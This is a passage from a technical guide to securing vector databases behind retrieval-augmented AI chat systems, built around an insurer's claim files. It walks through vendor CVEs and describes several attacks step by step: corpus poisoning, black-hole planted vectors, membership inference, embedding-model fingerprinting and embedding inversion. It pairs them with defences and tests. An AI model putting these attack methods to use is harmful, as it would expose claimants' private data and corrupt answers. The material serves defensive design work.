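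| Flaw | What the attacker needs | What the attacker can gain | Versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milvus, CVE-2025-64513 | Network access, no login | Administrator rights | Fixed in 2.4.24, 2.5.21 and 2.6.5 |
| Milvus, CVE-2026-26190 | Access to port 9091, no login | Control over data and credentials | Fixed in 2.5.27 and 2.6.10 |
| Chroma, CVE-2026-45829 | Access to its Python server, no login | Code execution | From 1.0.0, with no patch in 1.5.8 |
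| Chroma, CVE-2026-45831 | An account with limited access | Other tenants' data | From 0.5.0, with no patch in June 2026 |
| Chroma, CVE-2026-45832 | Any account | Other tenants' data | 0.5.0 to 1.5.9 |
| Qdrant, CVE-2026-25628 | A read-only account | The ability to add text to files on the server | Fixed in 1.16.0 |
| AnythingLLM, CVE-2026-24477 | Network access, no login | The key to its Qdrant database | Fixed in 1.10.0 |

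Milvus opens port 9091 by default for monitoring and management. Until a fix, the same port also accepted ordinary database commands without a password, so a firewall rule that covered only the main port left the data exposed.

The first Chroma flaw lets an attacker run code on the Python server without logging in. A request to create a collection can specify its embedding model. The server downloads that model from Hugging Face and runs any code the request marks as trusted, and only then checks the login and rejects the request. *ChromaToast Served Pre-Auth* (Tonglet, 2026) reports that 73% of the exposed Chroma servers found through Shodan ran version 1.0.0 or later. The vulnerable share is probably much smaller, because Chroma's standard start command and its recent container images use a different server, written in Rust, which doesn't have the flaw. Blocking the database's access to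 Hugging Face should also stop this attack.

### Keeping tenants apart

The insurer's fraud unit doesn't want claims adjusters to read its notes. It could put the notes in a separate collection that adjusters' searches never include. This is the simplest arrangement to check, but the database still has to control who can open each collection.

HiddenLayer's *RBAC Authorization Bypass* (2026) explains that Chroma's built-in role check tested whether a user had permission to read, but not which tenant's data the permission covered. An account meant to read one tenant's data could read every tenant's. A stricter check would not have protected requests to the older version of Chroma's interface. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-45832* reports that those requests reached the permission check with the tenant and database left blank, and HiddenLayer (2026) found that Chroma then looked up the collection by its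 identifier alone. OSV's *CVE-2026-45832* lists versions up to 1.5.9 as affected.

The insurer could instead keep all passages in one collection, label each with a department and filter every search by that label. This is convenient when many people have overlapping permissions, but a single query without the filter could expose passages from any department. The application should take the user's department from the login rather than the request, which the user might be able to change.

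It also matters whether the database filters before or after it looks for the nearest vectors. Suppose an adjuster asks whether the company accepted liability for a burst pipe at 12 Mill Lane, and the application normally retrieves five passages.

| Rank | Passage | Similarity | Can the adjuster read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fraud unit's note on the claim | 0.93 | No |
| 2 | Repair estimate | 0.90 | Yes |
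| 3 | Fraud unit's interview with the plumber | 0.88 | No |
| 4 | Claimant's first letter | 0.85 | Yes |
| 5 | Fraud unit's letter to the police | 0.84 | No |
| 6 | Settlement note | 0.81 | Yes |
| 7 | Loss adjuster's report | 0.79 | Yes |
| 8 | Claimant's second letter | 0.76 | Yes |

**Filtering after the search.** The database finds the top five and removes three, leaving only the repair estimate and the first letter. The chat model never receives the settlement note, which contains the answer. The adjuster can also tell that three hidden passages match the question, because other searches return five results. The adjuster could work out what the hidden passages are about by trying phrases such as "false invoice" or "police" and counting the results.

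**Filtering before the search.** The database searches only the passages that the adjuster can read, so it returns numbers 2, 4, 6, 7 and 8. The fraud unit's notes have no effect on the result.

Some applications fetch 50 passages, remove those the user can't read and keep the first five that remain. That would work here, but if permissions were unrelated to the subject, a user who can read only 1% of the collection would get half a passage on average. Filtering before the search is safer. It can make some search indexes slower or less accurate, so the insurer should measure search quality with the filter on. For a user with access to only 20,000 passages, the database could compare the question with every one.

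### Learning from the answers

Someone without direct access to the database may still learn about its contents by asking questions. In *membership inference*, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular document is stored. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that attackers can use features of the response, such as confidence scores.

For example, a claimant's employer might have a copy of a doctor's letter and want to know whether the claimant sent it to the insurer. An employer with access to the chat application could submit the letter's first paragraph as a question. A similarity score close to 1 would suggest that the letter is in the database. If the application hides its scores, the employer could ask about a detail that appears only in that letter and see whether the answer includes it.

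Letters written from the same template can cause false alarms. Suppose a test recognises 90% of stored letters but wrongly reports 5% of absent ones as stored. Among 1,000 people, of whom 10 had letters in the database, it would correctly flag 9 and wrongly flag about 50. If the employer thought there was a 50% chance that a particular person's letter was stored, a positive result would raise that estimate to about 95%. The attack is therefore more useful for confirming a suspicion about one person than for finding which people in a large group have letters stored.

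A user can also copy the passages themselves. The insurer's application displays five with each answer, so copying all 2 million would take at least 400,000 questions, and many more because results overlap. Limiting each account to 200 questions a day would restrict it to 1,000 passages a day. That would stop someone from copying the whole collection, but not from collecting every document about one claimant. Hiding the passages would prevent adjusters from checking the answers, and it may not help much, because the user can ask the chat model to repeat the text it received. The reliable protection is to retrieve only passages the user is allowed to read.

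### Identifying the embedding model

Several inversion methods require the attacker to know which embedding model produced the vectors. *Embedding Inference Attack* describes a way to identify the model from search results alone. The attacker needs a copy of the documents and a list of possible models that includes the right one.

1. The attacker builds a separate search system with each possible model.
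2. They ask the target system a question and note which documents it returns. They don't need the order or the scores.
3. They ask their own systems the same question and eliminate every model that returns a different set.
4. They repeat this until one model remains.

The researchers tested 13 models on about 7,400 web passages. When the system returned three documents, 1,249 of 7,433 ordinary questions (17%) could each distinguish all 13 models. With five documents, 4,547 (61%) could, because longer lists are less likely to match by chance. An attacker who chose questions at random usually needed only a few. The researchers also tried 33 unusual inputs (11 random strings, 11 instructions such as "Short answer only" and 11 questions about the system itself), and each one distinguished all the models.

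They also tested the attack on AnythingLLM with three embedding models. The chat model usually refused to answer random strings, but the application still displayed the retrieved passages, which were all the attacker needed.

Returning only documents above a minimum similarity can reduce the problem. With a threshold of 0.60 and three documents, the number of ordinary questions that worked fell from 1,249 to 194, and none of the strange inputs worked. But the right threshold depends on the model. At 0.60, LaBSE found almost none of the relevant documents. e5-large-v2 lost none even at 0.75, but only because nearly every document scored above the threshold, which presumably means it offered no protection either.

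Outsiders don't have the insurer's claim files, so they can't easily reproduce its searches. But if the database also holds published policy documents, questions that return only those documents might reveal which embedding model the insurer uses.

### Poisoned text

In *corpus poisoning*, an attacker adds entries to the database to change what people find. Mu and colleagues explain that a malicious text works only if the search retrieves it for the intended question and the chat model relies on it over other information.

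A claimant could attempt this with an ordinary letter. The claimant might repeat the question an adjuster is likely to ask, which brings the letter's vector close to the question's, and then write that the company accepted liability in full on 3 March. The insurer itself would add the letter to the database. The claimant has to guess the question well, so a letter about a burst pipe won't affect a search about a stolen car.

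An attacker who can write directly to the database has more options. UpGuard showed on its own Chroma database how such an attacker could add misleading documents, delete correct ones and send users to a site the attacker controls.

### The black-hole attack

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, describe an attack in which the attacker places vectors near the centre of the stored ones. These vectors become close neighbours of many different queries, so the attacker doesn't need to guess the questions.

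This works because one vector can be the nearest neighbour of several others. If three passages have vectors at right angles to one another, like the edges that meet at the corner of a box, each has a similarity of 0 to the other two. A vector midway between them has a similarity of 0.58 to all three, so it is the nearest neighbour of each. A space of 1,536 dimensions has room for 1,536 directions at right angles to one another, compared with two on a flat surface.

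With enough dimensions, the centre of a collection can be closer to each stored vector than any other stored vector is. If the vectors are independent and have a total variance of *m*, the average squared distance is about *m* from a vector to the centre and 2*m* between two vectors. With few dimensions, distances vary so much that a large collection will usually contain some neighbour closer than the centre. With many dimensions, distances stay near their averages, so the centre is nearest. Li and colleagues show that, for this to happen, the number of dimensions that carry substantial variation roughly has to exceed the logarithm of the number of vectors. In simulations, the centre was almost never the nearest neighbour with 10 dimensions, but could be the nearest for every vector with 1,000.

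Real passages form groups by subject, and a passage may be closer to a neighbour on the same subject than to the centre of the whole collection. Vectors placed at that centre made up only about 30% of the top ten results. The researchers therefore divided each collection into more than 3,000 groups and placed malicious vectors at the centre of each group, adding 1% to the collection's size. The table shows the range across three embedding models.

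| Collection | Malicious share of top ten results | Queries with at least one malicious result |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 68–77% | 90–94% |
| Natural Questions | 47–58% | 70–80% |
| MS MARCO | 30–55% | 46–72% |

The study's headline success rate of 94.4% is the highest figure in the last column. A query counts as a success if one of the ten results is malicious, even if the chat model does not use it. In a separate test of the effect on answers, one question-answering system's F1 score fell from 51.8 to 37.0 on HotpotQA and from 23.2 to 7.5 on a harder set of questions.

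A 1% addition would also be large, at 20,000 entries for the insurer. A claimant couldn't add them by sending letters, because the insurer computes each letter's vector and the attack requires choosing the vectors directly. The attacker would need a stolen password with write access, a database with no login, or a public dataset of ready-made embeddings that the victim downloads. Li and colleagues tested three such datasets, and the malicious vectors made up 71% to 76% of the top ten results.

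An attacker without a copy of the victim's vectors can embed public questions with the same model, group the resulting vectors and use the centres of the groups. This works because questions tend to resemble one another even when their subjects differ. This version of the attack took more than 30% of the top ten results in 10 of 14 collections. On HotpotQA it took 93%, more than the version built from the database's own vectors.

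### Defences against planted vectors

Some defences change the geometry of the vector space so that central vectors have fewer neighbours. Another runs test searches with a small sample of stored vectors, without embedding any new text, and removes any entry that appears unusually often in the results. These are the results on HotpotQA with one embedding model, against malicious vectors built from the database's own vectors.

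| Defence | Malicious share of top ten results | Search recall |
|---|---|---|
| Z-score normalisation | 83.1% | 85.8% |
| Centred L2 normalisation | 1.7% | 58.7% |
| noHub | 0.7% | 5.5% |
| Removing entries that appear too often | 7.1% | 96.3% |

Removing entries that appear often in test searches looks like the best choice, but it barely affected the version of the attack built from public questions, which still took 91.9% of the results. The test searches used stored passages, and these malicious vectors lie closer to questions. The insurer could try running the test searches with questions from its own logs instead.

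The SeCon-RAG filter had the same weakness, flagging 98.3% of malicious vectors in the first version and 13.5% in the second. TrustRAG, which examines each search's results, flagged 73.7% and 58.3%, but often left only one to three clean documents in the top ten. Inspecting the text doesn't reliably help, because the attacker can attach any text to a vector.

That freedom also makes the attack simple to check for. A planted vector usually won't match its text, so the insurer can embed the text again and compare the result with the stored vector. If 1% of entries were malicious, a random sample of 500 would have a 99.3% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). Replacing every vector with a new embedding of its text would remove the attack completely, though the malicious text would stay in the database with an ordinary vector. Li and colleagues consider this too expensive to do often,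 but it may be affordable for 2 million passages at the embedding prices mentioned earlier.

*VectorSmuggle* (2026) points out that access controls, encryption and logs don't examine the vectors themselves, and proposes signing them. If the insurer's document-loading service signed each vector together with its passage, an attacker with only a database password couldn't add an entry that passed the signature check.

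### Controls and tests

| Problem | Control | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Open database or faulty login | A private network, authentication and prompt updates | Try every port from an outside machine, including management ports, without a password |
| One tenant reading another's data | Separate collections for the most sensitive files, with permissions for each | Store a unique sentence in the fraud collection and search for it from an adjuster's account, through every version of the interface |
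| Missing results that reveal hidden files | Filtering before the search | Add five forbidden passages that match a question, and check that the adjuster's results stay the same |
| Membership inference | No similarity scores, and no retrieval of forbidden passages | Ask about a forbidden letter before and after deleting it, and compare the answers |
| Copying through questions | Daily limits and alerts for each account | Run a script that asks 1,000 varied questions, and see when someone notices |
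| Identification of the embedding model | A similarity threshold suited to the model | Submit random strings, which should return no passages |
| Poisoned text | A visible source for every passage | Submit a test letter with a false settlement date, and check whether adjusters can see who wrote it |
| Planted vectors | Write access only for the document-loading service | Embed a random sample again and compare the vectors |

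The insurer should run these tests on a copy of the database with invented claim files, and repeat them after each upgrade. The tenant tests need two ordinary accounts, because an administrator's account can read everything, so tests run from it would miss a fault like Chroma's.

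## Protecting stored embeddings

Even with good access controls, an intruder, a contractor or the company that hosts the database may copy the insurer's vectors. Several methods are meant to make such a copy less useful. The insurer should check what each method hides and from whom, and how much it reduces search quality or speed or increases storage. For example, a method that protects against someone who steals a disk may give no protection against someone who takes over the database program.

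### Adding noise

The simplest method adds a small random number to every number in an embedding *e* before storing it:

*y* = *e* + *n*

Each entry of *n* comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation *σ*. For the insurer's 1,536-number embeddings and a *σ* of 0.01, the noise has a typical length of *σ*√*d* = 0.01 × √1,536, or about 0.39. The original embedding has a length of 1, so an inverter that tries to match *y* exactly is matching a vector well away from the original.

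The noise affects search much less, because a passage's score changes only by the part of the noise that points in the same direction as the question's vector, typically just 0.01. Suppose the database ranks by dot product, and two passages score 0.90 and 0.88 against a question. The noise typically changes the gap between them by √2 × 0.01, or about 0.014, so the wrong passage ranks first about 8% of the time. With a *σ* of 0.1, it would rank first about 44% of the time.

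In *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured search quality and how much text the Vec2Text attack recovered, using scientific abstracts cut to 32 tokens. They measured search quality with nDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant results are nearer the top. They measured text recovery with ROUGE-1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is based on how many individual words the attack recovered.

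| *σ* | Search quality (nDCG) | Words recovered (ROUGE-1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.243 | 94 |
| 0.001 | 0.242 | 85 |
| 0.01 | 0.230 | 36 |
| 0.02 | 0.206 | 22 |

The favourable result for a *σ* of 0.01 came from testing a version of Vec2Text that was trained on clean vectors and made no allowance for noise. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that removes some of the noise before reconstructing the text. At the same noise level, the attack reached a token F1 of 77 on short texts, compared with 58 for a Vec2Text model trained on noisy vectors and 87 for one given clean vectors. It also scored 77 on medical exam questions, a type of text it hadn't trained on.

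Their attacker never sees a clean vector. Someone who stole the insurer's vectors would have an easier job, because they could use the public embedding model to produce any number of clean examples to train on.

The insurer would also have to add the noise to each vector only once and keep the result. If it re-embedded its passages every week with fresh noise, a thief with 25 old backups could average the 25 versions of each vector and cut the noise to a fifth.

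*Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026) proposes adding more noise to the dimensions that carry a chosen private concept and less to the rest. This suits searches that don't need the private concept, but the insurer's adjusters often search for the same injuries and diagnoses that the insurer would want to hide.

### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* turns "enough noise" into a mathematical guarantee. For any two texts A and B, and any set *S* of possible stored vectors, it requires that

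Pr[*y* in *S*, given A] ≤ exp(*ε*) × Pr[*y* in *S*, given B] + *δ*

If *ε* is small, any text would have produced the stored vector with almost the same probability, so a thief learns little from it. *δ* is a small allowance for cases where this guarantee fails.

In *SHARD*, Kurilenko (2026) calculated how much normally distributed noise this requires when *δ* is one in a million, then tested search on eight combinations of embedding model and text collection. The last column shows how often an attacker could match a noisy vector to its clean original among up to 5,000 candidates.

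| *ε* | exp(*ε*) | *σ* | Search quality (nDCG) | Vectors matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 8.4 | 0.011 at most | Almost none |
| 512 | About 10²²² | 0.072 | 0.017–0.062 | 96–99.5% |
| 32,768 | About 10¹⁴²³¹ | 0.008 | 0.30–0.68 | 99.5–100% |

Search became useful only at settings where the privacy guarantee is meaningless. The popular *σ* of 0.01 is close to the last row, so it provides no meaningful differential privacy either. In the middle row, the noise already makes search useless, yet someone with a copy of a letter could still confirm that the database contains it, because a letter resembles itself far more closely than a short question resembles the letter that answers it.

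Kim and colleagues tested their Zero2Text attack against LapMech and PurMech, two mechanisms that provide a looser kind of differential privacy, in which the permitted difference in probability grows with the distance between the two texts' embeddings. They used 200 medical texts and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, and set *ε* to between 0.25 and 4 times the number of dimensions. The embeddings had 1,536 dimensions, so *ε* ranged from 384 to 6,144.

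| *ε* divided by dimensions | ROUGE-L with LapMech | ROUGE-L with PurMech |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 25.6 | 25.6 |
| 4 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1 | 22.9 | 23.0 |
| 0.5 | 19.3 | 18.8 |
| 0.25 | 13.8 | 13.5 |

The weakest noise setting had almost no effect on Zero2Text's score. The strongest roughly halved it, to about what the older ALGEN attack achieved with no protection. Zero2Text doesn't remove the noise, so an attack that did might recover more. The study doesn't report how well search worked at these settings, so it can't show whether any of them would be a reasonable compromise between protection and search quality.

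### Secret transformations

Another approach changes every vector in the same secret way. The application changes each question's vector to match, so search still works.

The weakest version multiplies all vectors by a secret number. If the number is 50, (0.6, 0.8) becomes (30, 40). A thief divides by the new vector's length, which is 50, and gets (0.6, 0.8) back. The same step works for any positive number, so Feng and colleagues treat secret scaling as no protection.

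A secret rotation is harder to undo because it mixes the numbers together. But a thief who knows the original text of some stored vectors can use these text-vector pairs to work out the rotation, much as ALGEN aligns two models. In Kurilenko's test with 192-number vectors, 50 pairs put the right document first among 10,000 candidates 72% of the time, and 100 pairs did so every time. *Privacy-Preserving Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search on High-Dimensional Data* (2025) proves that several variants of a related scheme, which multiplies vectors by a secret matrix, also fail when the attacker has known pairs.

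Kurilenko's design divides the collection into groups and rotates the embeddings in each group with a different key. If known pairs leak at random, an attacker needs 8,192 of them for 256 groups, compared with 32 for a single key. An attacker interested in one group still needs only about 35 pairs from that group.

IronCore Labs sells Cloaked AI, which combines scaling, shuffling and a random change to each vector. In *There and Back Again*, the company's own account, Frederickson reports that an ordinary inverter produced nonsense such as "hub hub hub hub hub" from the protected vectors. An inverter trained on known pairs turned "I live in Hawaii" into "I am in Florida", and Frederickson concludes from this that attackers couldn't train an effective inverter.

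Later evidence contradicts that conclusion. Nouyep, Puys and Salva (2026), in *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality*, tested IronCore's software and two other schemes. With 200 to 400 known pairs, they undid each transformation well enough to reproduce at least 80% of the top ten search results. They recovered embeddings rather than text, but an attacker could then use the usual inversion methods to recover the text. With 500 to 1,200 pairs, they could also forge search queries that worked on vectors protected by IronCore's software.

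For the insurer, 400 pairs would be 0.02% of the collection. Claimants know what their own letters say, and anyone can read the insurer's published policy documents. A thief would still have to match each text to its vector, but file names or upload times stored with the vectors could reveal the matches.

A rotation keeps every distance the same, so even a thief without known pairs can see which passages are near-duplicates and which belong to the same subject. Nouyep and colleagues gave each of nine groups of documents its own key, and a standard clustering program still sorted the vectors back into those groups almost perfectly. At the insurer, such clustering could show which vectors belong to the fraud unit. *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Retrieval Augmented Generation with Distance-Preserving Encryption* (2026) adds that a curious server operator can count how often people retrieve each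 vector.

A secret transformation may help against a thief who has only the vectors and won't spend long attacking them, but the insurer shouldn't treat it as encryption in the usual sense.

### Searching encrypted vectors

*Homomorphic encryption* lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers and return an encrypted answer that only the key holder can read. It protects only what the system encrypts. This is often just the query, and encrypting the query doesn't make a stolen database any harder to read. Isozaki (2026), in *Billion-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search under Fully Homomorphic Encryption on a Single GPU*, describes a server that finds matches without seeing the query. *Hybrid privacy-aware semantic search* (2026) and Kurilenko's system find a shortlist by ordinary means, then use encrypted queries to rank it.

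*PRAG* (2026) encrypts the stored vectors and the search index as well. *GoldenRetriever* (2026) aims to complete an encrypted search without back-and-forth messages between user and server.

Another design splits the data between two servers. To store 0.6, the owner could give 17.2 to one server and −16.6 to the other. Neither server can work out the original value from its own number, but together they can calculate similarity scores. *Spruce* (2026) compares its own two-server system with earlier ones.

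| System | Search time | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| *Hybrid privacy-aware semantic search* | About 0.29 s | One million documents, no network delay |
| Kurilenko | 2.4–3.0 s | Ordering 128 candidates, no network delay |
| Isozaki | About 6 s | 1.39 billion vectors, with 90% recall |
| *Spruce* | 0.06–1.09 s | Two servers that don't share data, four collections |
| p²RAG, an earlier two-server system | 1.4–21.7 s | The same four collections |
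| *GoldenRetriever* | 1,052 s | Includes recovering the document |

The systems hide different information and ran on different machines, so these times can't be used to rank them. They do show that some encrypted search is now fast enough for an adjuster who can wait a second. *Spruce* kept 94% to 97% of normal search quality, but its times leave out building the index and other preparation. Bandwidth can also be a problem. Kurilenko's server sent back 30 MB for each question because it returned a separate encrypted score for every candidate. *A Unified Benchmark for Privacy-preserving Vector Search* (2026) compares several schemes on CPUs and GPUs and includes set-up and communication in its measurements, so it is a better starting point for choosing between them.

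None of these systems protects against an attacker who takes over the insurer's application, because the application has to read the results. The two-server design also fails if the operators combine their data, so the insurer would need two hosting companies with separate staff and passwords.

Confidential computing, described earlier for inference servers, is usually much faster because the processor works on unencrypted data inside protected memory. *MemTrust* (2026) reports a slowdown of less than 5% for the SurrealDB database, but warns of significant overhead for vector databases because their search indexes jump around in memory. The hardware also has a history of flaws. *Onyx* (2026) cites published attacks on two of Intel's versions, including Plundervolt, which used software to cause faults in the processor. The insurer could use such hardware to prevent a cloud provider's administrators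 from reading its embeddings, but an attacker with the database password would still get normal query results.

### Shadow queries

In September 2026 Feng and colleagues proposed leaving the passages' own embeddings out of the database altogether.

1. A language model reads a passage and writes ten short searches that ought to find it, called *shadow queries*.
2. The embedding model turns each one into a vector.
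3. The database stores these ten vectors in place of the passage's own, in random order.
4. A separate list records which passage each vector belongs to.
5. When someone searches, the database finds the nearest shadow queries and the application uses the list to fetch the passages.

A settlement note about 12 Mill Lane might produce "burst pipe claim 12 Mill Lane" and "was the Mill Lane plumber negligent". The method assumes that the thief can copy the vectors and query the embedding model but doesn't have the list, so the insurer would have to keep the list away from the database host.

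The researchers tested Vec2Text on 100 stored vectors from each of ten public collections. They cut every document to 32 tokens. The scores below are averages across the ten collections.

| Protection | Words of the document recovered (ROUGE-1) |
|---|---|
| None | 91 |
| Noise, *σ* = 0.01 | 40 |
| Shadow queries | 27 |
| Shadow queries, against an attacker who knows the method | 34 |

In the last row, the attacker looked for the ten vectors that seemed to belong together, inverted each one and asked a language model to reconstruct the document. Search quality changed little on most collections, with nDCG between 0.07 lower and 0.04 higher than without protection. But on one collection of arguments, the share of relevant documents found in the top ten fell from 66% to 55%.

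The low recovery scores probably overstate the protection. The real shadow queries have an average ROUGE-1 of 28 against their documents, and the attack's reconstructions scored 27, so Vec2Text may have recovered most shadow queries almost perfectly. This is plausible because Vec2Text works best on short texts. A thief who reads "Ms Hale's depression claim" has learned the sensitive part without recovering the letter. If the insurer left names and diagnoses out of the shadow queries, adjusters couldn't use them to find the letter.

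Full-length letters might be better protected, because ten short queries can't cover a whole page. The researchers found that search improved with full-length documents, but they didn't test the attack on them.

The insurer's 2 million vectors would become 20 million, and the 12.3 GB file would grow to 123 GB. If the language model took five seconds per passage, one copy would take about 116 days to write all the queries. Re-embedding passages to find planted vectors would also stop working unless the insurer kept the text of every shadow query, which would need protecting too.

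### Encrypting disks and storing less

*Encryption at rest* makes files on disk unreadable without a key. It adds little overhead and doesn't affect search results. It would have stopped the contractor who took an unencrypted backup, unless the contractor could also get the key. But the database has to decrypt the vectors to search them, so an attacker who controls the database process or logs in with a stolen password still gets the decrypted data.

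Deleting vectors is the only certain way to prevent their theft. The insurer can start with those from the training letters that an engineer indexed for one afternoon. It could also store the passages separately and keep only a random identifier next to each vector. Someone who copied the vector database would then have to invert the vectors instead of reading the text, though the application would need one more lookup per search.

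Removing names before embedding would also help. An adjuster could select the claim by its number and then search only that claim. This wouldn't work for every question, so the insurer should test it on real ones. Even without names, a rare injury or an address might identify someone.

Keeping embeddings for less time reduces both the number a thief can steal and the damage from future attacks. Suppose 60% of the insurer's 2 million passages concern claims that closed more than three years ago, and adjusters almost never search them. If the insurer deletes those vectors, a thief can steal only 800,000. The insurer can embed an old file again if someone reopens the claim.

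Deleting a claimant's letter means deleting all of these:

- the passage and its vector, including versions from older embedding models
- the entry in the search index, since some databases only mark entries as deleted and remove the data later
- copies on replicas, in caches and on test systems
- copies in backups

Records are hardest to delete from backups, because removing one record from a large encrypted file is rarely practical. The insurer can let each backup expire after, say, 35 days, and keep a list of deleted identifiers so that it can repeat the deletions whenever it restores a backup. To test this, it can delete an invented letter that is in last week's backup, restore that backup and search for a sentence from the letter.

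### Whether embeddings are personal data

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), data is personal if it relates to someone who could be identified by means reasonably likely to be used. Regulators have said more about trained models than about vector databases. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that a large language model doesn't itself store personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which represents the EU's national authorities, was more cautious in Opinion 28/2024 that December. It said a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data is insignificant.

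Neither document settles whether a stored embedding is personal data, but the Board's test would be hard for the insurer's vectors to pass because Vec2Text recovered so many names from clinical notes. The insurer can also link each vector to a claim file, so the vectors are almost certainly personal data in its hands, and many concern health, which has stricter rules. It is less clear whether they are personal data for an outside host. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that data with names replaced by codes may be personal for one organisation and not for another, depending on whether each can identify the people. A host that could run a public inversion tool would have trouble arguing that it can't identify the people in the data.

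Encrypting or rotating the vectors doesn't change this for the insurer, because it holds the key. If a claimant has a right to have a letter erased, the insurer should erase the letter's embedding too.

### A set of measures for the insurer

The insurer runs its own database and doesn't need to hide its queries from it, so ordinary measures are the best value. It should encrypt the disks and backups and keep the keys on another system. It should also store passages separately from vectors, delete vectors for old claims and let backups expire. It can leave out noise and shadow queries until someone tests them on full-length documents and counts the names and diagnoses that leak. A thief who knows about the noise can partly remove it.

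| Who the attacker is | What helps | What the attacker can still get |
|---|---|---|
| A thief with a stolen disk or backup | Encryption, with the key elsewhere | Nothing useful without the key |
| An intruder with the database password | Separate passages and fewer vectors | Whatever inversion recovers from the remaining vectors |
| An intruder in the claims application | User permissions and daily limits | Passages that the application can fetch |
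| A dishonest database administrator | Separate administrators for vectors and passages, and logs that neither can edit | The vectors |
| A thief who already has a copy | Only deletions made before the theft | Everything that future attacks can recover |

The largest remaining gap is in the second row. An intruder could copy all 800,000 vectors in a few minutes, so the insurer also needs an alert for any account that reads far more than a search requires.

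If the insurer later moves to a hosted database, the host's staff become another threat. Protected hardware would then be the easiest option to adopt. If the insurer's regulator didn't accept it, the insurer could try a two-server system on the roughly 50,000 most sensitive letters and measure the delay before moving the rest.
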